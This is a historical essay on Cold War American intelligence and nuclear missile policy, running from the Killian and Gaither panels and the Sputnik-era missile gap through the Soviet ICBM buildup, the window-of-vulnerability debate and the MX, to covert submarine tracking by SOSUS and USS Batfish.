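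After the Teapot Committee had persuaded the air force, a larger panel under James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, persuaded President Eisenhower, who had asked for a study of surprise attack. According to MIT AeroAstro, Killian's 42 scientists and engineers held 307 meetings with defense and intelligence organizations, had unrestricted access to their projects, and delivered their report on February 14, 1955. They recommended giving the ICBM the highest national priority, developing a shorter-range missile that could be ready sooner, and better protecting the American bomber force. Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, led the work on intelligence. He and Killian had already helped persuade Eisenhower in November 1954 to build the U-2, a spy plane that could fly above Soviet air defenses. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the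 241st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records that on March 17, 1955, before the panel briefed the full council, the two men met with Eisenhower in his office for a separate session on intelligence and covert activities.

Even with the president's agreement, approval procedures still slowed the ICBM program. Bowie (1955), in *Memorandum From the Director of the Policy Planning Staff (Bowie)*, told the acting secretary of state that the Pentagon already rated the ICBM "highest priority", but that about 180 other projects reportedly had the same rating. Streamlining the approval procedures might save a year or more. In September Eisenhower therefore gave the program priority "above all others", and in November the Pentagon cut the number of offices that had to review it from 42 to 10.

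Access to the president helped the scientists, but it can't be the whole explanation, since NSC-68 had also reached the president in 1950, with the secretary of state's support. The Killian panel described a more specific danger than NSC-68 had. A missile would give at most fifteen minutes' warning, and enough accurate missiles could destroy American bombers on the ground. The panel's main remedy was equally specific, which was to give an existing program top priority. It was also much cheaper. Donald Quarles, the secretary of the air force, expected a one-time increase of about $1 billion in the defense budget, whereas NSC-68 implied tripling that budget for years.

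Officials even foresaw the political shock. According to the National Security Council's minutes for September 8, 1955, Herbert Hoover Jr., the acting secretary of state, predicted that nothing could damage American foreign relations more than the Soviet Union demonstrating an ICBM first. Arthur Flemming, director of the Office of Defense Mobilization, warned that the program could flare up into an intensely emotional political issue.

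Without public pressure, though, the program was easy to trim. According to an official Defense Department history, Quarles demanded savings in 1956. Schriever's office removed 40 of the 120 planned missiles and cut its estimate for fiscal 1958 from $1.672 billion to $1.335 billion. In the summer of 1957 Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, set out to hold spending on strategic missiles to $1 billion a year. On August 1 Eisenhower and the council agreed to limit overtime, suspend production of the shorter-range missiles and lower the priority of Titan, the second of two ICBM designs. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, said he had no evidence of anything new or dramatic in the Soviet missile program, according to minutes archived by ICAAD. Three weeks later the Soviet Union flew the world's first ICBM.

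### How Sputnik became a missile crisis

Few officials who followed the subject were surprised that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite. The United States and the Soviet Union had both promised to launch one during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific program that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. The CIA had twice estimated when the Soviet Union could do it. Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* quotes Eisenhower's aide Andrew Goodpaster recalling that the president had been worrying about such a launch for three years or more. Eisenhower cared less about the satellite than about what it revealed about Soviet progress toward a long-range missile.

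The United States could probably have launched a satellite first. Four days after Sputnik's launch, Quarles told Eisenhower that the army's Redstone rocket could have put a satellite into orbit a year or more earlier. The administration had instead given the job to Vanguard, a scientific project at the Naval Research Laboratory, partly to avoid disturbing the missile programs. Quarles also saw an advantage in coming second. No government had protested when Sputnik passed over its territory, which helped establish that satellites could legally fly over other countries. This was useful to Eisenhower, who wanted satellites that could photograph the Soviet Union.

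Officials and the public learned of the launch at the same time, as Birkland's definition requires, but officials already knew far more than the public about the Soviet missiles behind it, which counted against them once it came out. On October 21 the trade magazine *Aviation Week* revealed that American radars in Turkey had been tracking Soviet missile tests for two years. Other news outlets complained that the administration had responded to solid intelligence of Soviet progress by cutting its own programs, a complaint that was partly true after the decisions of August.

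NASA historians note that the furor over Sputnik, a metal sphere 22 inches across, took several days to build, as politicians and journalists told the public what it meant for national security. Senator Stuart Symington of Missouri called the satellite more proof of growing communist superiority in missiles and blamed Eisenhower's budget cutting. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said the Soviets beyond doubt had "the ultimate weapon". Wilkinson, in *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space*, finds that within 48 hours American newspapers were treating the launch as evidence of Soviet missile superiority. Wang (2015), in *Sputnik Moments*, recounts that the physicist Edward Teller called the launch a defeat worse than Pearl Harbor.

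Part of this was sound. The rocket that launched Sputnik was the same type that had flown as an ICBM in August, so the Soviet Union clearly had a missile with the necessary range. But the launch did not show how accurate the missile was, whether a warhead would survive reentry, or how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. Soviet engineers needed such a powerful rocket partly because they had not learned to make small instruments and light alloys.

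Several of the people who offered the alarming interpretation stood to gain from it. Symington and Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, both hoped to run for president in 1960. On the night of the launch, Johnson planned an investigation, and he opened hearings on November 25. Defense companies and scientists could expect larger contracts and grants. Some were no doubt sincerely afraid, but their fear is hard to separate from their self-interest.

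Eisenhower tried to calm the country but did it badly. *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter in the book *Eisenhower for Our Time*, describes his press conference of October 9 before 245 reporters. He said Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", but conceded that its weight had astonished scientists and that he wished the United States were further ahead in missiles. He gave two televised speeches in November and then had a mild stroke. On December 6, in the first attempt to launch an American satellite, the rocket exploded on its pad in front of the press.

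Eisenhower's most reassuring evidence was secret. U-2 planes had been photographing parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found no sign that it was preparing to deploy ICBMs. Allen Dulles urged Eisenhower to tell the public about the flights, but he refused because he did not want to jeopardize them. He therefore had to ask people to trust his judgment without telling them the evidence behind it.

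### How frightened the public was

The historian Yanek Mieczkowski disputes later accounts, which often describe a national panic. He argues that the vast majority of Americans did not panic and that politicians and journalists generated the crisis. Wilkinson also finds no single story in the press of the time. Some people wrote to newspapers to defend Eisenhower or scold his critics, and some articles praised the Soviet achievement.

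None of this evidence measures public fear very well. People who write to newspapers are not typical, and Eisenhower had information in early November that fear had spread through the population. His Gallup approval rating fell from 79 percent in January 1957 to 57 percent in November, but the economy was weakening and he had just sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce school desegregation. Mieczkowski's point about politicians and journalists is stronger because their behavior is much better documented. Within days, members of Congress and editors were demanding action, before anyone could have known what most voters thought.

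### The Gaither report

In April 1957 Eisenhower appointed a panel, named for its first chairman, Rowan Gaither, to assess a proposal to spend $40 billion on shelters against nuclear attack. The panel went well beyond that question. Its report reached the National Security Council on November 7, four days after the Soviet Union launched a second, much heavier satellite with a dog aboard.

The panel's first concern, according to council minutes in the ICAAD archive, was that Soviet bombers might destroy the Strategic Air Command, the main American retaliatory force, in a surprise attack. It also warned that by 1959 the command's bombers could be almost completely vulnerable to Soviet missiles. To protect them, it proposed getting them into the air faster, spreading them over more bases and building blast shelters for them. It also wanted to increase the first group of ICBMs from 80 to 600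 and the shorter-range land-based missiles from 60 to 240, and to speed up Polaris, a missile that submarines could fire from under water. These measures would cost an extra $3 billion to $5 billion a year for five years, not counting the shelters for civilians.

Eisenhower accepted some of the measures but thought that adopting all of them would damage the economy. The historian David Snead criticizes the panel for never assessing how likely Soviet leaders were to risk an attack. It worked from what the Soviet Union might soon be able to do, and assumed that Soviet missiles were well ahead of American ones. The report was secret, but in December the *Washington Post* published a summary that described the United States as being in the gravest danger in its history. Eisenhower could not publicly rebut it without revealing the U-2.

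### What was new after Sputnik

The missile figures in the table come from *Air & Space Forces Magazine* and from the council decisions collected in the CIA's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) and Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile (IRBM) Programs* (1960).

| Program | Before Sputnik | After Sputnik |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas and Titan ICBMs | 8 squadrons planned | 13 squadrons in December 1957, 20 in December 1958, 27 in January 1960 |
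| Thor and Jupiter shorter-range missiles | Production suspended in August 1957 | Deployment order for both in November 1957 |
| Polaris submarines | In development | Top priority in January 1958; authority for 9 submarines in December 1958 and 12 in January 1960 |
| Minuteman solid-fuel ICBM | Early research | Full development from February 1958 |
| Bombers on ground alert | Began October 1, 1957 | A third of the force by 1960 |
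| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | None | February 1958 |
| National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) | Smaller aeronautics agency with about $100 million a year | October 1958 |
| National Defense Education Act | Plan in preparation | September 1958, about $1 billion over four years |

ARPA, an office for advanced military research, was the clearest case of a new institution. NASA took over the staff and laboratories of an existing aeronautics agency, though it had a much larger job. The bombers had begun standing ready on their runways three days before Sputnik. The missile programs already existed, but the planned ICBM force more than tripled in just over two years. At about nine launchers per squadron, the January 1960 plan came to some 240 missiles, well short of the 600 the Gaither panel wanted.

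The quickest measures had been prepared before the launch. On October 5, the day after it, Wilson approved an existing Atlas production plan. Marion Folsom, the secretary of health, education and welfare, had been unable to get aid for school construction through Congress because of disputes over desegregation. He later recalled that he and Eisenhower had decided before Sputnik went up to emphasize science and mathematics. Eisenhower used the alarm to get things he wanted, including a science adviser in the White House, a job he gave to Killian, and a 1958 law that strengthened the secretary of defense against the rival services. In Kingdon's terms, the president was a policy entrepreneur, even though he thought the public problem was exaggerated.

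Together, Sputnik, the Gaither report and Democratic claims that the country had fallen behind added about $2 billion to the defense budget, an increase of around 5 percent. The budget had more than tripled after the invasion of South Korea. Shanahan (2014), in *Eisenhower's Parallel Track*, goes further, arguing that Sputnik had no impact on the policies Eisenhower already had in place. This is persuasive for spy satellites, which Eisenhower had wanted for years, but not for missiles. In August 1957 he was cutting missile programs, and by December he was expanding them.

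### The gap that was not there

In the late 1950s, "missile gap" meant a Soviet lead in ICBMs that many Americans expected to open around 1960. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that the gap was the difference between the number of missiles analysts thought the Soviet Union could build and the number the United States planned to build. According to an August 1958 intelligence estimate quoted in the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*, the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962.

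By 1960 the American agencies disagreed widely in their forecasts, which appear in *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a memorandum for a senior CIA official.

| | Soviet ICBMs, mid-1961 | Soviet ICBMs, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force forecast | 200 | 700 |
| CIA forecast | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy forecast | 50 | 200 |
| Later figure | 4 deployed | 105–120 launchers (estimate for October 1963) |

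In early September 1961 the official estimate of Soviet strength was still 50 to 100 launchers, although State Department records show that analysts had begun to think it too high. Later that month a new estimate, which appears in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut the figure to between 10 and 25. Even this was too high, because the Soviet Union had deployed only four missiles, at Plesetsk in northern Russia, and counting the pads at its test range would add only one or two. The CIA's forecast for mid-1961 was nearly 40 times the number deployed, and the air force's was 50 times. The first American Polaris submarine, which went on patrol in November 1960, alone carried 16 missiles.

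Self-interest probably influenced the estimates, since the air force wanted the most missiles and made the highest forecast. But the army and navy, which were competing with the air force for money and had reason to play down the threat, still overestimated it by a factor of 12. The agencies all knew that Soviet factories could produce many missiles and wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders would order them. The first Soviet ICBM was huge, exposed and slow to fuel, so Nikita Khrushchev's government built only a handful while it waited for something better. Eisenhower had been reluctant to buy too many of the first American ICBMs for much the same reason. British analysts, who worked from very similar raw intelligence but made different assumptions, made more accurate estimates of Soviet ICBMs.

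Khrushchev encouraged the error by boasting. U-2 flights could correct it only slowly, because each photographed a narrow strip of a very large country, and missiles might have been elsewhere. In April 1960 a group of American analysts reported that the test range was the only operational Soviet ICBM site. This contradicted the official estimate, but the agencies set up a permanent group to keep looking. The flights ended the next month, when the Soviet Union shot down a U-2. That August an American satellite returned its first film from orbit, and satellites could cover in days what the planes had covered in years. The CIA's 1968 *Talking Paper on Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* acknowledges that the estimates had "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects and that the agencies did not correct them until 1961. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap and narrowly won the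 presidency before that correction.

### Overdue investment or a needless arms race

Historians have mostly praised Eisenhower's restraint and the institutions the crisis produced. Wang notes that federal support for research grew dramatically for about a decade. The phrase "Sputnik moment" draws on this favorable account. President Obama used it in 2011 to argue for spending on science, and others have since applied it to a Chinese weapon test in 2021 and to advances in AI. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) gives a darker account, in which the false gap helped set patterns in the nuclear arms race that outlasted the Cold War.

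Some of the military measures were sensible even though the forecasts were wrong. American bombers sat in the open on a limited number of bases. In an estimate reproduced in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, analysts judged that one possible Soviet program could severely damage most of those bases in a first salvo by about mid-1961. Nobody could rule that program out at the time. Keeping bombers on alert and putting missiles in submarines were hedges against an unconfirmed threat, and they would have made a disarming strike harder whether the Soviet Union had four missiles or 400. The idea of a secure retaliatory force also predated the scare. In *Notes by Killian for Presentation to the President*, Killian pointed out that Eisenhower's science advisers had urged one in all their reports since 1955.

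The number of land-based ICBMs is harder to defend. Missiles in hardened silos are difficult to destroy, so some of them served the same purpose as the submarines. But additional missiles did little to help American forces survive an attack, and they threatened a Soviet force that consisted of a few exposed launch pads. The error about Soviet numbers doesn't fully explain the buildup, because the Kennedy administration learned the truth in its first year and kept building. By then the air force had its own goals for the size of the missile force, the factories were running, and Congress had spent years hearing that the country was behind.

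As early as August 1955, Eisenhower said that the United States should develop a few of these missiles as a threat, but not 1,000 or more, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 257th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). By 1967 the air force had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos.

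## The Soviet missile buildup, 1965–1983

In the mid-1960s, as the United States was completing its 1,000 Minuteman silos, the Soviet Union began building hundreds of missile silos, which American satellites could count. Over the next fifteen years Soviet missiles also came to carry more warheads and became more accurate, until many Americans believed that a Soviet first strike could destroy nearly all of their country's land-based missiles. Specialists reacted to the trend fairly early, but most politicians took it up only in the late 1970s, when official estimates had begun to exaggerate it.

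### Counting silos

The Soviet Union had a handful of ICBMs in 1961. It had nearly 700 launchers in mid-1967, 858 in mid-1969 and 1,371 in mid-1970, according to *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a CIA history by the former analyst Raymond Garthoff. The Soviet force passed the American total of 1,054 in 1969 and stopped growing at about 1,600 in the early 1970s, when the SALT I arms control agreement froze the number of launchers on both sides.

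American analysts counted the existing silos well and forecast the next year or two accurately, but their longer-range forecasts were far too low.

| Year of forecast | Target date | Forecast ICBM launchers | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| 1964 | Mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | Mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | Mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

Even the air force, which had made the highest forecasts during the missile gap, expected no more than 900 Soviet launchers in 1970. Analysts assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, and that a few hundred would be enough. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told an interviewer in 1965 that the Soviets had decided they had lost the race in numbers and were no longer competing in it (Balzer 2024, *Knowing Your Enemy*). The idea that a few hundred missiles were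 enough did not fit even American thinking, since the United States had already bought more than 1,000 ICBMs in the name of deterrence.

In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter drew attention to these errors. He compared official American forecasts from the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that the forecasts had repeatedly been too low. His finding undercut the popular idea that Washington had driven an arms race by always exaggerating the threat. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, reports Wohlstetter's view that the term "arms race" misled as much as it informed, though Gray thought it fair enough for two rivals who watched each other's weapons so closely.

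In The New York Review of Books in 1979, a former special assistant to Eisenhower disputed Wohlstetter's claim. He argued that the Soviet threat had seldom turned out worse than the worst case in the estimates, citing the missile gap and a series of false alarms about Soviet missile defenses. He had a strong case on missile defenses. Estimates in the late 1960s had allowed for as many as 7,000 Soviet interceptors, but the Soviet Union settled for one site near Moscow, which a treaty limited to 100. But he conceded that American intelligence had significantly underestimated the ICBM buildup for several years.

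Both men were right about the cases they chose. The more serious problem is that Wohlstetter's finding went out of date almost at once. A 1989 CIA review found that every annual estimate from 1974 through 1986 predicted that the Soviet Union would modernize its missiles and bombers faster than it did. One reason was that analysts had based their deployment forecasts on the rapid buildup of the late 1960s, a pace the Soviet Union never approached again. Analysts had expected too many missiles in 1960 and too few in 1965, and after that surprise they overestimated the pace of modernization.

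### More warheads and better aim

After SALT I, the buildup continued as both sides put more warheads on each missile. Engineers had learned to aim each warhead on a missile at a different target, using what were called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs). The United States deployed them first, in 1970. Pentagon officials argued that the extra warheads were needed to overwhelm Soviet missile defenses, most of which were never built. MIRVs were therefore largely a response to the wrong danger, and they increased the real danger that one side could destroy the other's missiles in an attack. When each missile carries one warhead, an attacker uses up at least one missile for every missile it destroys, but when each carries several, a fraction of one side's force can threaten all of the other's.

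The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVed missiles in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year. By 1983 it had more than 5,000 of them on nearly 1,400 launchers, while the United States had about 2,150 on 1,047, according to the report of the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983). The comparison looked alarming partly because it left out submarines, which carried about 5,000 American warheads and almost 2,000 Soviet ones. The United States was ahead in 1980 across all long-range weapons, with 9,200 warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000.

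Numbers alone would not have put the silos at risk, because a silo is a small target encased in concrete. Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads land. If misses scatter evenly in all directions, the chance that one warhead destroys a silo is

P = 1 − 0.5^((L/CEP)²)

where L is the lethal radius, the greatest distance at which the explosion still destroys the silo. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, assumes that a Minuteman silo fails at a pressure of 1,500 pounds per square inch. A half-megaton explosion at ground level produces that pressure out to roughly 320 meters. The last column below adds Podvig's assumption that 15 percent of warheads fail to work.

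| CEP | Chance that one working warhead destroys the silo | Silos left out of 1,000 after two warheads each |
|---|---|---|
| 700 meters | 13% | About 780 |
| 370 meters | 40% | About 430 |
| 220 meters | 77% | About 120 |

Increasing the yield helps much less than improving accuracy, because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield. For the warhead in the middle row, doubling the yield to one megaton raises the chance of destroying the silo from 40 to 56 percent, while halving the CEP to 185 meters raises it to 87 percent. Matching that through yield alone would take a four-megaton warhead, eight times as powerful as the original.

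The first two rows of the table roughly match the Soviet MIRVed missiles of the mid-1970s and their improved versions of about 1980, according to Soviet records that Podvig found in the papers of a Communist Party defense official. The third row uses the lower end of American analysts' estimates for the improved versions. If the missiles were 150 meters more accurate, 120 silos would survive instead of 430. Analysts had to infer accuracy from radio signals and tracking data because they couldn't determine it from photographs of silos.

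Real attacks would be less predictable than the formula suggests. Debris from one explosion might destroy the next warhead on its way to the same silo, which Podvig's calculation leaves out. Soviet crews had also tested their missiles over only about 6,300 kilometers, but American silos were at least 8,000 kilometers away.

### From the estimates to the campaign trail

The first prominent warning came too early and was wrong. In 1969 Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, said that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to launch a disarming first strike. His evidence was the SS-9, a large missile that had released three warheads in tests. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, pressed the CIA to reconsider its judgment that the warheads could not be aimed at separate targets. Within about a year, all the intelligence agencies agreed that the CIA had been right.

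The analysts did foresee the later danger, predicting in an early 1974 estimate that the threat to the Minuteman force would be high by 1982. James Schlesinger, secretary of defense from 1973 to 1975, had already begun to act. As Balzer recounts, he ordered a more powerful warhead and better guidance for Minuteman and went ahead with two new missiles, the land-based MX and the submarine-launched Trident D5. No dramatic event prompted these decisions. Schlesinger had spent years studying the Soviet military at RAND, and he wanted both to offset Soviet numbers and to exploit the American lead in digital guidance.

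Critics of détente, the policy of relaxing tensions with Moscow, thought the estimates greatly understated the Soviet threat. In 1976 several members of a White House advisory board on intelligence persuaded George Bush, then director of central intelligence, to let outsiders examine the same secret evidence and write a competing estimate. The main panel, known as Team B and led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. It warned that within ten years Soviet leaders might expect to have enough superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly. The main conclusions soon leaked to the press.

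Most of Team B's specific corrections to the official estimate made it less accurate. The panel predicted 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the Soviet Union had 235. It expected a mobile missile defense system that never appeared. It found no evidence of a new Soviet method for tracking submarines and treated that absence as ominous. It also said economic limits would not slow the Soviet military buildup, just as Soviet leaders were cutting the growth of military spending. Garthoff, who harshly criticizes these errors in his CIA study, had argued against the alarm at the time, but figures such as the bomber count don't depend on his opinion.

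Some of the same people were then organizing the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that campaigned for more defense spending and against a second arms agreement, SALT II. One of its leaders was Paul Nitze, who had directed the drafting of NSC-68 and served on the Gaither panel. He and his allies turned the missile statistics into a story with several steps:

1. The Soviet Union fires about 210 of its 1,400 ICBMs and destroys some 90 percent of the American ones.
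2. The president still has submarines and bombers, but the submarines' missiles are too inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos.
3. The president could order an attack on Soviet cities, but the Soviet Union has enough missiles left to destroy American cities in return.
4. The president therefore does nothing, and Soviet leaders, knowing this in advance, can get their way in a crisis without firing.

Supporters of the argument used the term "window of vulnerability" for the period from the early 1980s until the new American missiles arrived. The argument's last two steps are the weak ones. A Soviet leader would have had to risk the country on a guess that an American president would not retaliate with thousands of remaining warheads after more than a thousand nuclear explosions in the United States. U.S. intelligence estimated that American submarines and bombers alone could destroy more than 70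 percent of the Soviet Union's economic value.

Two shocks in late 1979 gave the argument much more force. In November, Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage, and in late December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, and the United States never ratified the treaty. In the 1980 election campaign, Ronald Reagan promised to rebuild American military power after what his supporters called a decade of neglect. Neither event had added warheads to the Soviet arsenal, and the hostage crisis didn't involve the Soviet Union. But the crisis made the United States look weak, and the invasion made Soviet leaders look willing to use force.

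### What leaders notice

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) examines how leaders and intelligence agencies judge an adversary's intentions. It draws on 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports from three cases: the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union as détente collapsed, the Reagan administration's view of it as the Cold War ended, and Britain's view of Nazi Germany before the Second World War.

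The evidence strongly supported what Yarhi-Milo calls the selective attention thesis, which holds that leaders and intelligence agencies find different kinds of evidence credible. Leaders favor vivid information, which is personal and emotionally involving, and interpret it through their own theories and expectations. They sometimes ignore costly signals, which are actions too burdensome for a state to take as a bluff. According to Debenedetti's (2016) summary of her argument in *Q&A*, intelligence analysts concentrate on factors such as military capability. Support was mixed for two rival theories, one holding that observers infer an adversary's intentions mainly from its behavior and the other that they infer them mainly from its weapons.

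A missile force that grows by 250 launchers a year is about as costly as a signal can be, but a president sees it as a line on a chart. If Yarhi-Milo is right, a threat visible only in statistics will alarm analysts long before it alarms the people who set budgets. Those people will respond only after something vivid, such as an invasion or an angry meeting, which may have little to do with the statistics. The invasion of Afghanistan changed what many Americans believed the Soviet missiles were for, and they began to see the buildup already on the charts as evidence of a plan. A warm summit could have the opposite effect even while the number of missiles kept rising.

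Agencies that concentrate on capabilities can also misjudge intentions. As Podvig points out, American analysts inferred Soviet aims largely from the size of the Soviet buildup, but size is weak evidence of purpose. From the same missile counts in 1976, the intelligence chiefs of the military services saw a drive for world dominance, while the State Department's analysts saw an effort not to fall behind. Schlesinger and Nitze are partial exceptions to the thesis, since both were policymakers who responded to statistics. Unlike most presidents, they had spent much of their careers studying Soviet forces.

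### A missile with nowhere to live

The MX was supposed to solve the problem of vulnerable silos. It carried up to ten accurate warheads, and the air force wanted to base 200 of the missiles in a way that could survive an attack. Under Carter's plan, trucks would shuttle them among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah, so that Soviet planners would have to attack every shelter. At two warheads per shelter, this would have taken 9,200, far more than the Soviet ICBM force carried. In a 1981 survey, the CIA acknowledged that Soviet planners worried about having to use all their ICBM warheads on the MX alone.

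People in both states objected to the plan, which needed a great deal of land and water, and Reagan dropped it in 1981. In November 1982 he proposed instead to build the silos close together, so that the first Soviet explosions would wreck the warheads arriving behind them (Belfer Center, 1983). Few members of Congress trusted this theory, and Congress withheld the money for production.

Reagan then appointed the bipartisan President's Commission on Strategic Forces, led by Brent Scowcroft, a retired air force general. In April 1983 it reported that the country had been asking for too much in seeking a land-based missile that could survive a Soviet attack by itself. Minuteman had been able to do so for almost two decades, and officials had kept trying to regain that ability. The commission judged the missiles, submarines and bombers together. If the Soviet Union launched everything at once,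 its submarine-launched missiles would hit the American bomber bases more than 15 minutes before its ICBMs reached the silos, leaving the president time to fire the American ICBMs. If it delayed the submarine-launched missiles so that everything arrived together, the bombers would have time to take off. American submarines at sea would survive either way.

After explaining why the silos mattered less than people thought, the commission recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos. Reagan endorsed the plan, but Congress eventually paid for only 50. The commission also proposed a small missile with one warhead, probably on a mobile launcher, which suited the problem better. It would be hard to find and hardly worth attacking, whereas two Soviet warheads that destroyed an MX would eliminate ten American ones. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Senators Cohen,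 Nunn and Percy asked Reagan to start work on the small missile at once and to propose that both countries scrap two warheads for each new one they deployed. The United States tested the small missile but canceled it after the Cold War.

The commission gave Congress a sound reason to stop worrying about the window of vulnerability, so a critic quoted by the Belfer Center was too harsh in calling its report a recipe for acquiring the MX and nothing more. But the commission also argued that the United States needed the MX to threaten Soviet silos the way Soviet missiles threatened American ones, so a program meant to protect American missiles ended up adding to American counterforce.

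### An alarm about ten years early

The Minuteman silos were going to become vulnerable eventually, but American analysts misjudged when. After flight tests of improved Soviet missiles in late 1977 and early 1978, they concluded that the Soviet Union had already reached an accuracy they had not expected until the early 1980s, and they moved up the date of Minuteman's vulnerability to 1980–81. One projection in the 1978 estimate showed only 17 of the 1,000 silos surviving an attack in 1988.

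By early 1984 a new estimate had lowered the assessed accuracy of Soviet missiles. In 1985 analysts revised the CEP of the SS-19, one of the two missiles that had caused the most concern, from about 220 meters to about 390. According to Soviet records, it was between 350 and 430. The next estimate postponed the projected date of Minuteman's vulnerability to the early 1990s. Podvig calculates that in 1991, the year the Soviet Union dissolved, its force barely reached the ability to destroy silos with which American intelligence had credited it ten years earlier.

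Garthoff and Podvig differ on how much Team B contributed to the mistake. Podvig notes that the estimates after 1976 assumed that the first Soviet MIRVed missiles were more accurate, at about 400 meters instead of 470. Garthoff attributes the larger error to the flight tests. The earlier estimate of 470 meters, which Team B had attacked as complacent, already overstated the missiles' accuracy. Soviet records show 650 to 700 meters.

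Officials in 1978 could not have known any of this, and it was reasonable for them to prepare for a danger that might come early. Better communications with the forces and quieter submarines were good hedges however accurate Soviet missiles turned out to be. Politicians were less justified in speaking with near-certainty about a first strike that depended on a disputed measurement of that accuracy.

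They were also too sure of the buildup's purpose. Soviet records show heavy spending on silos, electronics and mobile launchers that could survive an attack, and the Soviet military shelved a guided warhead that would have made its missiles much more accurate. Podvig concludes that the buildup was meant mainly for retaliation and that the inertia of the defense industry kept it going. Balzer thinks Moscow wanted superiority, though he too cites a Russian official who described an arms race among Soviet weapons makers. Missiles built for retaliation can still be fired first, so the records are better evidence of Soviet motives than of how dangerous the buildup was.

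Soviet missiles were more vulnerable than American ones. The United States estimated that Soviet silos could withstand blast pressures of 5,000 pounds per square inch or more, but the best could withstand only 1,500, and about 40 percent could withstand no more than 150. Podvig estimates that only about 300 Soviet ICBMs would have remained for retaliation after an American attack in 1979, and that this number fell as American missiles improved. In 1981 Soviet intelligence began a worldwide alert for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. The alert peaked in late 1983.

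## The hidden American ability to track Soviet missile submarines

From the late 1960s, American attack submarines secretly followed Soviet missile submarines on patrol, sometimes for weeks, and could have sunk some of them at the start of a war. Soviet leaders could not see this advantage by counting weapons, as the United States could count Soviet silos by satellite, because it came mostly from better listening. Spies eventually told them much of what they had missed. But they had ordered their most effective countermeasure, a missile that could reach the United States from Soviet waters, before the most damaging of those spies volunteered.

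### Listening across an ocean

Light and radar penetrate seawater poorly, but sound can cross an ocean. Sound slows as the water gets colder with depth, then speeds up again as the pressure rises. Sound waves bend toward the layer where they travel slowest, so noise that enters this layer tends to stay in it and can travel hundreds of miles with little loss. In the 1950s the U.S. Navy began using this effect with the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), a network of hydrophones (underwater microphones) on the seabed, connected by cable to processing centers on shore. In July 1962 an array near Barbados detected a Soviet nuclear submarine passing between Greenland and Britain, thousands of miles away.

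Geography also made Soviet submarines easier to track. The Yankee class, as NATO called the main Soviet missile submarine of the time, began patrolling off the United States in the late 1960s. Its missiles had a range of only about 1,600 nautical miles, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, so it had to sail far into the Atlantic or Pacific to use them. Boats from the Soviet Northern Fleet had to pass through the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, and those from Vladivostok had to pass close to Japan.

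They were also noisy. The first Soviet nuclear submarines had two reactors and two fast-turning propellers, and their machinery sat directly on the hull, which passed the machinery's vibrations into the water as steady tones. Those tones carried a long way and helped operators identify the type of submarine.

SOSUS could locate a submarine only roughly. Patrol aircraft then narrowed the search by dropping floating hydrophones, or a quieter American attack submarine intercepted the Soviet one and followed it. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes how SOSUS and the aircraft could often find a target again after an attack submarine lost it. The American submarines followed so closely that they collided with their targets at least three times in 1970 alone.

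### The patrol that Batfish followed

The Submarine Force Museum gives an unusually full account of one such operation, in 1978. American spy satellites and a Norwegian intelligence effort sponsored by the CIA detected signs that a Yankee was about to leave its base on the Kola Peninsula, in far northwest Russia. The attack submarine USS *Batfish* left Norfolk, Virginia, to intercept it, towing a 1,100-foot line of hydrophones. A SOSUS array based in Norway picked up the Yankee as it rounded the North Cape, and *Batfish* found it in the Norwegian Sea on March 17.

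*Batfish* followed the Yankee for 51 hours and then lost it in a severe storm. A patrol aircraft from Iceland made intermittent contact the next day. Late on March 21 the Americans regained firm contact between Iceland and the Faroe Islands, and *Batfish* then trailed the Yankee for 44 days and 8,870 nautical miles. The Yankee carried 16 missiles and was on alert for 19 of those days, much of the time about 1,600 nautical miles from the American coast.

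The Soviet captain made this easier by keeping to a schedule. The Yankee came up to periscope depth twice a day and turned at fixed times to listen for anything behind it. It also used its active sonar often, which was unusual for a Yankee on patrol, and each pulse gave away its position. Commander Thomas Evans, the captain of *Batfish*, had no doubt that Soviet crews would have changed their tactics in a war.

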